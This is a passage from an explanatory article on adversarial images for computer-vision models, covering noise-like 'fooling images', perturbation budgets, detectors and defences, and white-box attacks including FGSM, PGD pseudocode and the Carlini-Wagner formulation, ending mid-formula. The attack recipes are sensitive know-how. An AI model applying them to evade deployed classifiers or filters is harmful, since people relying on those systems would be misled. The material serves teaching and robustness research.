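# Adversarial images: how noise-like inputs fool computer-vision models, and how models are defended

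## How image classifiers work and what counts as an attack

An adversarial image is a picture built to make a computer-vision model give a wrong answer. Most start as ordinary photographs. For example, an attacker might shift the colours in a photograph of a lion by amounts too small for people to notice, and the model then labels it "library". Other adversarial images were never photographs. They look like television static or abstract patterns, yet a model labels them as a lion or a motorcycle with near-total confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called these "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

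Researchers call the added change a perturbation and write it as δ, so an original image x becomes the adversarial image x + δ. Definitions differ on whether an image grown from random noise also counts as adversarial. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. Much technical work uses a narrower definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, requires a natural-looking input very close to a real one. An image grown from noise fits neither definition well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition, any input that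 an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, which covers both altered photographs and images grown from noise.

NIST calls both evasion attacks. The attacker changes only the input to the finished model. Tampering with the training data or the model is called poisoning, which is a separate subject.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form one long list, or vector. Most experiments in this field use one of two public collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog and truck, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its most common version, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Models typically take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.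 A third collection, MNIST, contains grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. Researchers usually divide every value by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, which is why papers give attack sizes as fractions such as 8/255.

An image classifier is a function from a list of pixel values to a label. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear step. Training finds good weights. The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence. A standard ImageNet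 classifier has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of its 1,000 classes add up to 1 even when the input is static.

### Loss and gradient

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is another list, with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises.

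Suppose an image has two grey pixels, with values 0.6 and 0.4, and a model has two classes, "cat" and "dog". The model's score for "cat" is 4 times the left pixel plus the right pixel, or 2.8. Its score for "dog" is the left pixel plus 3 times the right pixel, or 1.8. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.73 for "cat", and if the image shows a cat, the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about −0.81 for the left pixel and +0.54 for the right, so an attacker can raise the loss by darkening the left pixel and brightening the right.

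Moving each pixel by 0.1 in those directions changes the scores to 2.5 and 2.0, lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.62 and raises the loss to 0.47. Moving each by 0.2 produces a tie at 2.2, and moving them any further changes the answer to "dog". With only two pixels, changing the answer takes a shift of a fifth of the brightness range, which anyone would notice. A photograph has thousands of values that an attacker can change at once.

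Training and attacking a network use the same calculus. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss while the images stay fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts the pixels while the weights stay fixed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients during training, also computes the attacker's gradient efficiently. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has the main tool for attacking it.

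### Image encoders and CLIP

Many newer systems have no fixed list of classes. They contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers representing its content. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. They learned to produce similar lists for matching pictures and texts and dissimilar lists for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with those of the candidate class names and picks the closest. With this method, it equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known ImageNet classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

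*Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) uses two versions of CLIP, one that produces 512 numbers per picture and one that produces 768. Many models that take in pictures and answer in text use CLIP's image encoders, so a perturbation that misleads the encoder can affect tasks other than classification.

### How large a change is

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, which reduces the list of changes δ to a single number. The L∞ norm (also "max norm") is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation is allowed to have.

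The standard L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. That gives 17 settings for each value and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel, most of them hard to tell apart. Values near the ends of the scale have less room, so a red value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11. Because the attacker can change every pixel at once, a CIFAR-10 picture can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Both attacks and defences therefore need methods that don't rely on trying every version.

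An L2 limit works differently because the attacker can choose how to distribute the change across the image. The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on the scale where full brightness is 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by a little over two of the 255 steps each, or change a single value by 127 steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. A result under one norm therefore cannot replace a result under the other, even on the same pictures.

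### The attacker's goals and knowledge

In security research, a threat model is the full set of assumptions about an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (including the budget). They argue that experiments can't refute claims about a defence unless its threat model is stated.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(x + δ) ≠ y and the targeted goal as C(x + δ) = y*, where C is the classifier, y is the true label and y* is the attacker's chosen label. With 1,000 classes, the targeted condition is much stricter. Older security papers sometimes use "targeted" differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli,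 2017) reserves the word for attacks on particular inputs or users, and uses "specific" error for what most vision papers would call a targeted attack.

An attacker may know everything about a model or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the weights and gradients are hidden, and the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. NIST's taxonomy places a range of gray-box attacks in between, such as those in which the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

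Most evaluations of defences assume a white-box attacker, even though black-box attacks are more realistic. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because designs leak. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

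### What the norm leaves out

A norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would spot the difference, but pixel values change by far more than 8 steps wherever a dark edge meets a bright background, so for most images the shifted copy lies well outside any usual budget. Two images can also be at the same L2 distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks plainly spoiled.

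Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom need their changes to an image to be invisible. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but the viewers want to watch the match and will tolerate odd cropping. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a deployed system whose attackers would need a perturbation that nobody could detect, and found no compelling case.

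The little evidence available from actual attacks supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimised perturbations.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats. They defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails when each pixel may move by 8 steps will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The rule is also precise enough for two laboratories to compare results. The first argument seems right for an attacker who can set pixel values directly. It is less clear for one who must use a printed sign and somebody else's camera, since that attacker can make bigger changes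 but has much less control over the pixels that reach the model. The two papers, which share Ian Goodfellow as an author, are less opposed than they sound. Failing the norm test is informative even though passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe in the street.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without knowing both the attack and the budget.

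Robust accuracy differs from clean accuracy because it measures worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary would search for it deliberately. Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as safe only if no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower. Carlini and colleagues list many defences whose reported robustness collapsed under better attacks.

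Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, to make the numbers comparable. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 defended models from that leaderboard, published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 budget had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 pictures, it labels 9,360 correctly but mislabels 1,832 of those under AutoAttack. The 98 models in that category averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The usual budget for ImageNet is half as large, 4/255.

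### Where the subject began

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision. NIST's taxonomy traces the earliest work to 1988, while Biggio and Roli date the field itself to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images. Once filters could extract that text, spammers covered it with random noise patterns, creating a kind of adversarial image by hand, without using gradients.

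The modern method dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to build attacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The paper showed an MNIST "3" altered so that a simple linear classifier labelled it a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. Its main concern was malware hidden in PDF files, where an attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it by adding five to ten keywords to the file. The distance was meant to reflect the attacker's effort, not how visible the changes were.

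In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested deep networks, then the new state of the art in object recognition. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one test, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

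Random noise was far less effective than adversarial changes at fooling networks. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the networks they were made for to zero.

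## Images that look like static but are read as objects

Szegedy and colleagues started from photographs and looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues searched, without a starting photograph, for any image that a network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence, whatever it looked like. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were static or abstract designs.

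### Breeding an image

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidates through random changes and selection. The version they used, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place per class, holding the best image found so far for that class. It works as follows:

1. Create images from random pixel values.
2. Pick one image at random and mutate it.
3. Feed the mutant to the network and read its probability for every class.
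4. For each class where the mutant scores higher than the current best image, put the mutant in that place.
5. Return to step 2.

The search uses only the network's output probabilities, which makes it a black-box attack.

The look of the images depends heavily on how the program stores them. Under direct encoding, it stores every pixel value separately, which takes 196,608 numbers for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each number starts with a one-in-ten chance of changing in a mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the images look like television static.

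The alternative was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutations change the network, so a single mutation can redraw the whole picture. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave repeats the pattern down the image. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, which showed that this encoding could produce them.

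### What the networks accepted

The digit classifier was a version of the LeNet network with an error rate under 1%. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that the classifier labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached the same confidence just as easily. They didn't look like digits either, although images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars and images for "2" a horizontal bar near the bottom.

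AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Patterned images fooled it much more easily, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly and 60.3% on all test photographs, so its confidence was useless for telling the patterned images from real ones.

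The patterned images did worst on dogs and cats, which take up many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, but the experiment doesn't show which is right. The network may have learned these animals better because it had more training pictures of them. Or the search may have struggled to raise the score for one breed of spaniel without also raising the scores of similar breeds, which would lower the softmax confidence for the first breed.

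An attacker who has the model's weights can make these images without evolving them. Nguyen and colleagues also started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, then used the gradient of one class's probability with respect to the pixels to repeatedly adjust the pixels and raise that probability. This method, known as gradient ascent, took the confidence to 99.99% while the images stayed mostly unrecognisable. When they also shrank the pixel values towards the average at every step, traces of the object became easier to see, and the confidence fell slightly.

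Goodfellow and colleagues thought even this took more work than necessary. On CIFAR-10, they started with random noise and adjusted it with a single gradient step towards a chosen class. The model then assigned that class at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes. They acknowledged that ImageNet might need a longer search because it has many competing classes.

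They also fed 10,000 samples of plain noise to a digit classifier, which gave some digit more than 50% confidence in 98.35% of cases. This is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the noise came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, about two-thirds of its values lie outside the range of any real image. The labels were lopsided, with 45.3% of the false positives labeled "5" and none labeled "8", so getting a particular digit still required a search.

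### Do the images fool other networks?

Images that fool one network sometimes fool another. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights and evolved patterned images to fool each one. On average, both copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. For digits, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

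Networks with different designs gave matching labels less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label for 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, random guesses would match about 0.1% of the time, so the images must contain something that both networks learned to respond to. Averaging the outputs of three networks gave little protection. After 4,000 generations, the search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

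### Why a classifier can be certain about static

The lack of a "none of these" option explains why the network labels static, but not why it does so with 99% confidence, since it could instead give each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1%.

This happens partly because a classifier is trained only to tell its classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that one class has and the others lack. The image evolved for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. None had the overall shape of the object. Many images repeated the same element, and the network's confidence often dropped slightly when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies. They concluded that the networks had learned local features more than global structure. They thought people who didn't know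 the intended class would not name it, but later experiments found that people can beat chance when choosing from a list.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this by contrasting discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and a region can extend far beyond the training photographs that shaped it. A generative model also learns p(x), the probability of the image itself, so it could lower its confidence in a label when the image is unlike anything in the training data.

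The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows why confidence can rise with distance from the training data. It gave its image scores of 2.8 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", which made the probability of "cat" 0.73. Multiplying both pixels by 10 raises the scores to 28 and 18. The gap between them grows from 1 to 10, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.99995, even though no picture can contain pixels that bright.

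Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number α makes a ReLU network's softmax confidence approach 1, under a mild condition on the weights. ReLU is a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built on it splits the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, which drives the confidence toward 1.

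Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. To test images within the valid range, they multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then clipped the values back to that range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

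A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, scores an input by its distance from stored points, so its confidence drops for inputs far from those points. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave one the same noise, it made no confident errors. But they could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data well.

Defences based on generative models have had similar results. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate generative model for each digit. Their classifier checks how well each model reproduces the input, and assigns all digits equal probability when none does so well. Using gradient ascent from noise, they found no unrecognisable image that the classifier labelled confidently. But a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly,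 far below ordinary classifiers.

### Training on static

One possible defence is to add a class for nonsense images and train the network to use it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their patterned images, but it failed for digits. They bred images to fool the network, added them to an eleventh class, retrained the network, and bred new ones, for 15 rounds. By the end, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set, but the network's median confidence in newly bred images was still 99.15%.

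On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence score from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and didn't help without that imbalance. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures to the new class, although it had never trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned to recognise the CPPN style rather than nonsense images in general. That style is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

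Hein and colleagues showed the same limitation with static. They trained CIFAR-10 networks to spread their probability evenly over the ten classes when given smoothed random noise. They tested the networks on new noise, and on noise that an attack had changed to maximise the networks' confidence, shifting each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | Mean confidence on plain noise | Mean confidence on optimised noise |
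|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% |
| With plain noise | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With optimised noise | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Training on plain noise eliminated high-confidence predictions on plain noise but barely reduced them on optimised noise. Training on optimised noise worked for both, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, it did not reliably prevent high confidence on images made in a different way. When Hein and colleagues repeated their multiply-and-clip test on a network trained this way to read house numbers, the network still gave 50.2% of the images more than 95% confidence.

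A redesigned output layer can prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class with a special form and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones as inputs move far from the training data. The guarantee concerns very distant inputs, so it does not by itself establish how a network treats static whose pixels all lie within the normal range.

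### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A system can reject inputs that seem unfamiliar, called out-of-distribution inputs, instead of learning to recognize nonsense images. The simplest detector rejects any image for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

Rejecting images that the model classifies with low confidence works reasonably well when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two more refined detectors of this kind, which caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed up to 99.8% once an attack had optimised the images. The detectors fail because an attacker who wants a confident wrong label raises the model's confidence, and high confidence gets an image past the threshold.

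Detectors that use some other score face the same difficulty, because the attacker can target that score. *RODEO* (2025) describes an attacker repeatedly adjusting the pixels of an unfamiliar image to lower its outlier score until the detector accepts it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard comparisons of add-on detectors leave out attackers altogether.

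A defence against small changes to photographs does not necessarily protect a model against noise-like images. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images. Attacks that started from ordinary test images produced the attacker's chosen label 22.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% for attacks that started from random noise. Schott and colleagues also found unrecognisable images that a digit classifier trained the same way labelled with at least 90% confidence.

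Detectors designed to resist attacks have had mixed results. They are often measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports AUROC of about 78% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 when its method uses five noise samples. At 8/255, it falls to between 55% and 57%. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a decline of only 6.72% under a strong attack, but the share of unfamiliar images that its detector wrongly accepts doubles. The two methods faced different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank them. They do suggest that a detector's AUROC can stay fairly high while it accepts many more hostile images.

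### Newer models

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which compares patches of an image with one another. They also tried a simpler attack, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if the target class's confidence rises. The table gives median confidence over the 1,000 classes, with the number of images tried per class in brackets.

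| Network | Static (8,000) | Static (50,000) | Patterns (50,000) | Few pixels on black (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2014 mostly because the search was too short. The newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool with static, reaching 95.08% at the original search length. The theorem about ReLU networks can't explain this, since vision transformers use other non-linear steps. The attack that produced the images in the last column changed fewer than 4% of the pixels and left the rest black.

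Retraining with a fooling class again gave uneven protection. It cut ResNet-50's median confidence on static from 79.51% to 2.60% but did not lower ViT-B/16's. When Gupta and colleagues tripled the number of attempts, the few-pixel attack reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks. However, they retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained the full network, so this is not a strong test of what retraining could achieve.

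CLIP scores how well a picture matches any text the user supplies, so "random noise image" can be one of the options. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) tested that caption alongside the titles of ten famous artworks. Plain noise matched the noise caption best, with a similarity of 0.28 against at most 0.18 for any title. They then used gradients to optimise a single image, starting from noise, to match all ten titles at once. This image scored at least 0.54 on every title, while the real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The optimised image scored only 0.24 on the noise caption, so CLIP rated every title a better match than the correct description.

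ViT-B/16 (2020) and CLIP (2021) do not answer in free text. A current multimodal model can reply that a picture is only noise, but how reliably it would do so for optimised static is an open question. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives some indirect reason for doubt, since it found that multimodal models describe pictures nobody has supplied, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from their descriptions of real ones.

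## Computing a perturbation with full access to the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Researchers pose the problem in two ways. One fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here L is the loss and y is the correct label. The other way fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change:

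minimise ‖δ‖, subject to C(x + δ) = t and every pixel value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

C is the classifier and t is the attacker's chosen label. The fixed-budget version suits testing because the attack on each image either succeeds or fails. The smallest-change version measures how much each image must change before the model misclassifies it.

The smallest perturbation depends on the norm, even for the two-pixel classifier described earlier. Its "cat" score exceeds its "dog" score by 3 times the left pixel minus 2 times the right pixel, which is 1.0 for the example image. Under the L∞ norm, the smallest change that produces a tie darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one by 0.2 each. Under the L2 norm, it darkens the left pixel by 0.23 and brightens the right one by 0.15, because the left pixel has more effect on the difference between the scores.

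For this classifier, one line of algebra gives both answers. A deep network's scores are nonlinear functions of the pixels, so attacks on it have to search for a perturbation and may not find the best one.

### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues started from the smallest-change version. Its condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

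minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The loss is now computed for the attacker's label t, so it falls as the model becomes more confident in t. The constant c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, while if c is too low, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that makes the model output t.

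The solver was L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the latest gradient alone. This procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but network losses are not, so the result is an approximation.

The method is also slow, because it runs a full optimisation for every value of c on every image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this made it impractical to train networks on adversarial images, since such training requires new ones throughout.

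### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues found a much cheaper attack by asking what the best perturbation would be if the model were linear. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation changes this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε, and no choice restricts any other. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker therefore uses the whole budget on every value and matches the sign of its weight:

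δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ)

Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the rise is εmn.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, each value's change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together the changes add 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs of the changes at random, the perturbation would have the same L∞ norm, but most of the contributions would cancel. The typical change in the score would then grow with the square root of the number of values, giving √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. In a two-class model where this score is the gap between the classes, a change of 0.96 multiplies the odds of the wrong class by 2.6, while a change of 0.017 raises them by less than 2%.

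A network isn't linear, but very close to a given image its loss behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient playing the part of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The symbol ∇L(x, y) stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

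For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That budget is large, but they note that people can still read the digits easily. With the same budget, a deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

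### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes the largest step the budget allows. If the gradient changes along the way, some pixels move in the wrong direction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit the fix to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who took several smaller steps, computed a new gradient before each one and kept the total change within the budget.

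Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this attack in its now standard form, projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step has the form

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, replaces an image that has left the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. For an L∞ budget, projecting just means clipping each value. The full procedure is:

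```
input: image x, correct label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps K

x′ ← x + a random amount between −ε and ε for each pixel value
x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)
repeat K times:
    g  ← gradient of L(x′, y) with respect to x′
    x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)
    x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)
    x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)
    if the model's label for x′ is not y: return x′
return "no adversarial image found"
```

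A targeted attack needs three changes. The loss uses the chosen label t in place of y, the step subtracts α · sign(g) instead of adding it, and the loop stops when the model's label is t. For an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and rescales δ to length ε whenever δ becomes longer than ε.

The table below traces one pixel through seven steps, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The pixel's red value is originally 120 and can range from 112 to 128, and its blue value is originally 3 and can range from 0 to 11. The gradient signs are invented for illustration. An arrow marks each value that the attack clipped.

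| Step | Sign for red | Red value | Sign for blue | Blue value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | 123 | | 1 |
| 1 | + | 125 | − | −1 → 0 |
| 2 | + | 127 | − | −2 → 0 |
| 3 | + | 129 → 128 | + | 2 |
| 4 | − | 126 | + | 4 |
| 5 | + | 128 | + | 6 |
| 6 | + | 130 → 128 | + | 8 |
| 7 | + | 130 → 128 | + | 10 |

The red value ends at its upper limit. The blue value falls at first, then the gradient changes sign, perhaps because other pixels have changed. If the gradient at the original image also pointed downward for blue, FGSM would have set blue to 0 and left it there. PGD ends with blue at 10, above its original value. Seven steps of 2 can move a value by 14, nearly the full width of the permitted range, so an unlucky random start does little harm.

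Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist them. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and 20 steps to 45.8%. Restarting PGD from new random points also strengthens the attack. On their MNIST network, 40 steps from one starting point left 93.2% of digits correctly labelled, while 100 steps from each of 20 starting points left 89.3%.

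PGD might stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as points chosen at random from the permitted region. Yet for any one image, the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network that withstood PGD would also withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that there could be isolated, higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

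### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest-change version and asked which way of writing it down works best. They tried seven formulas for "the model gives label t", each combined with three ways of keeping pixel values valid. Their final L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

with

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ)

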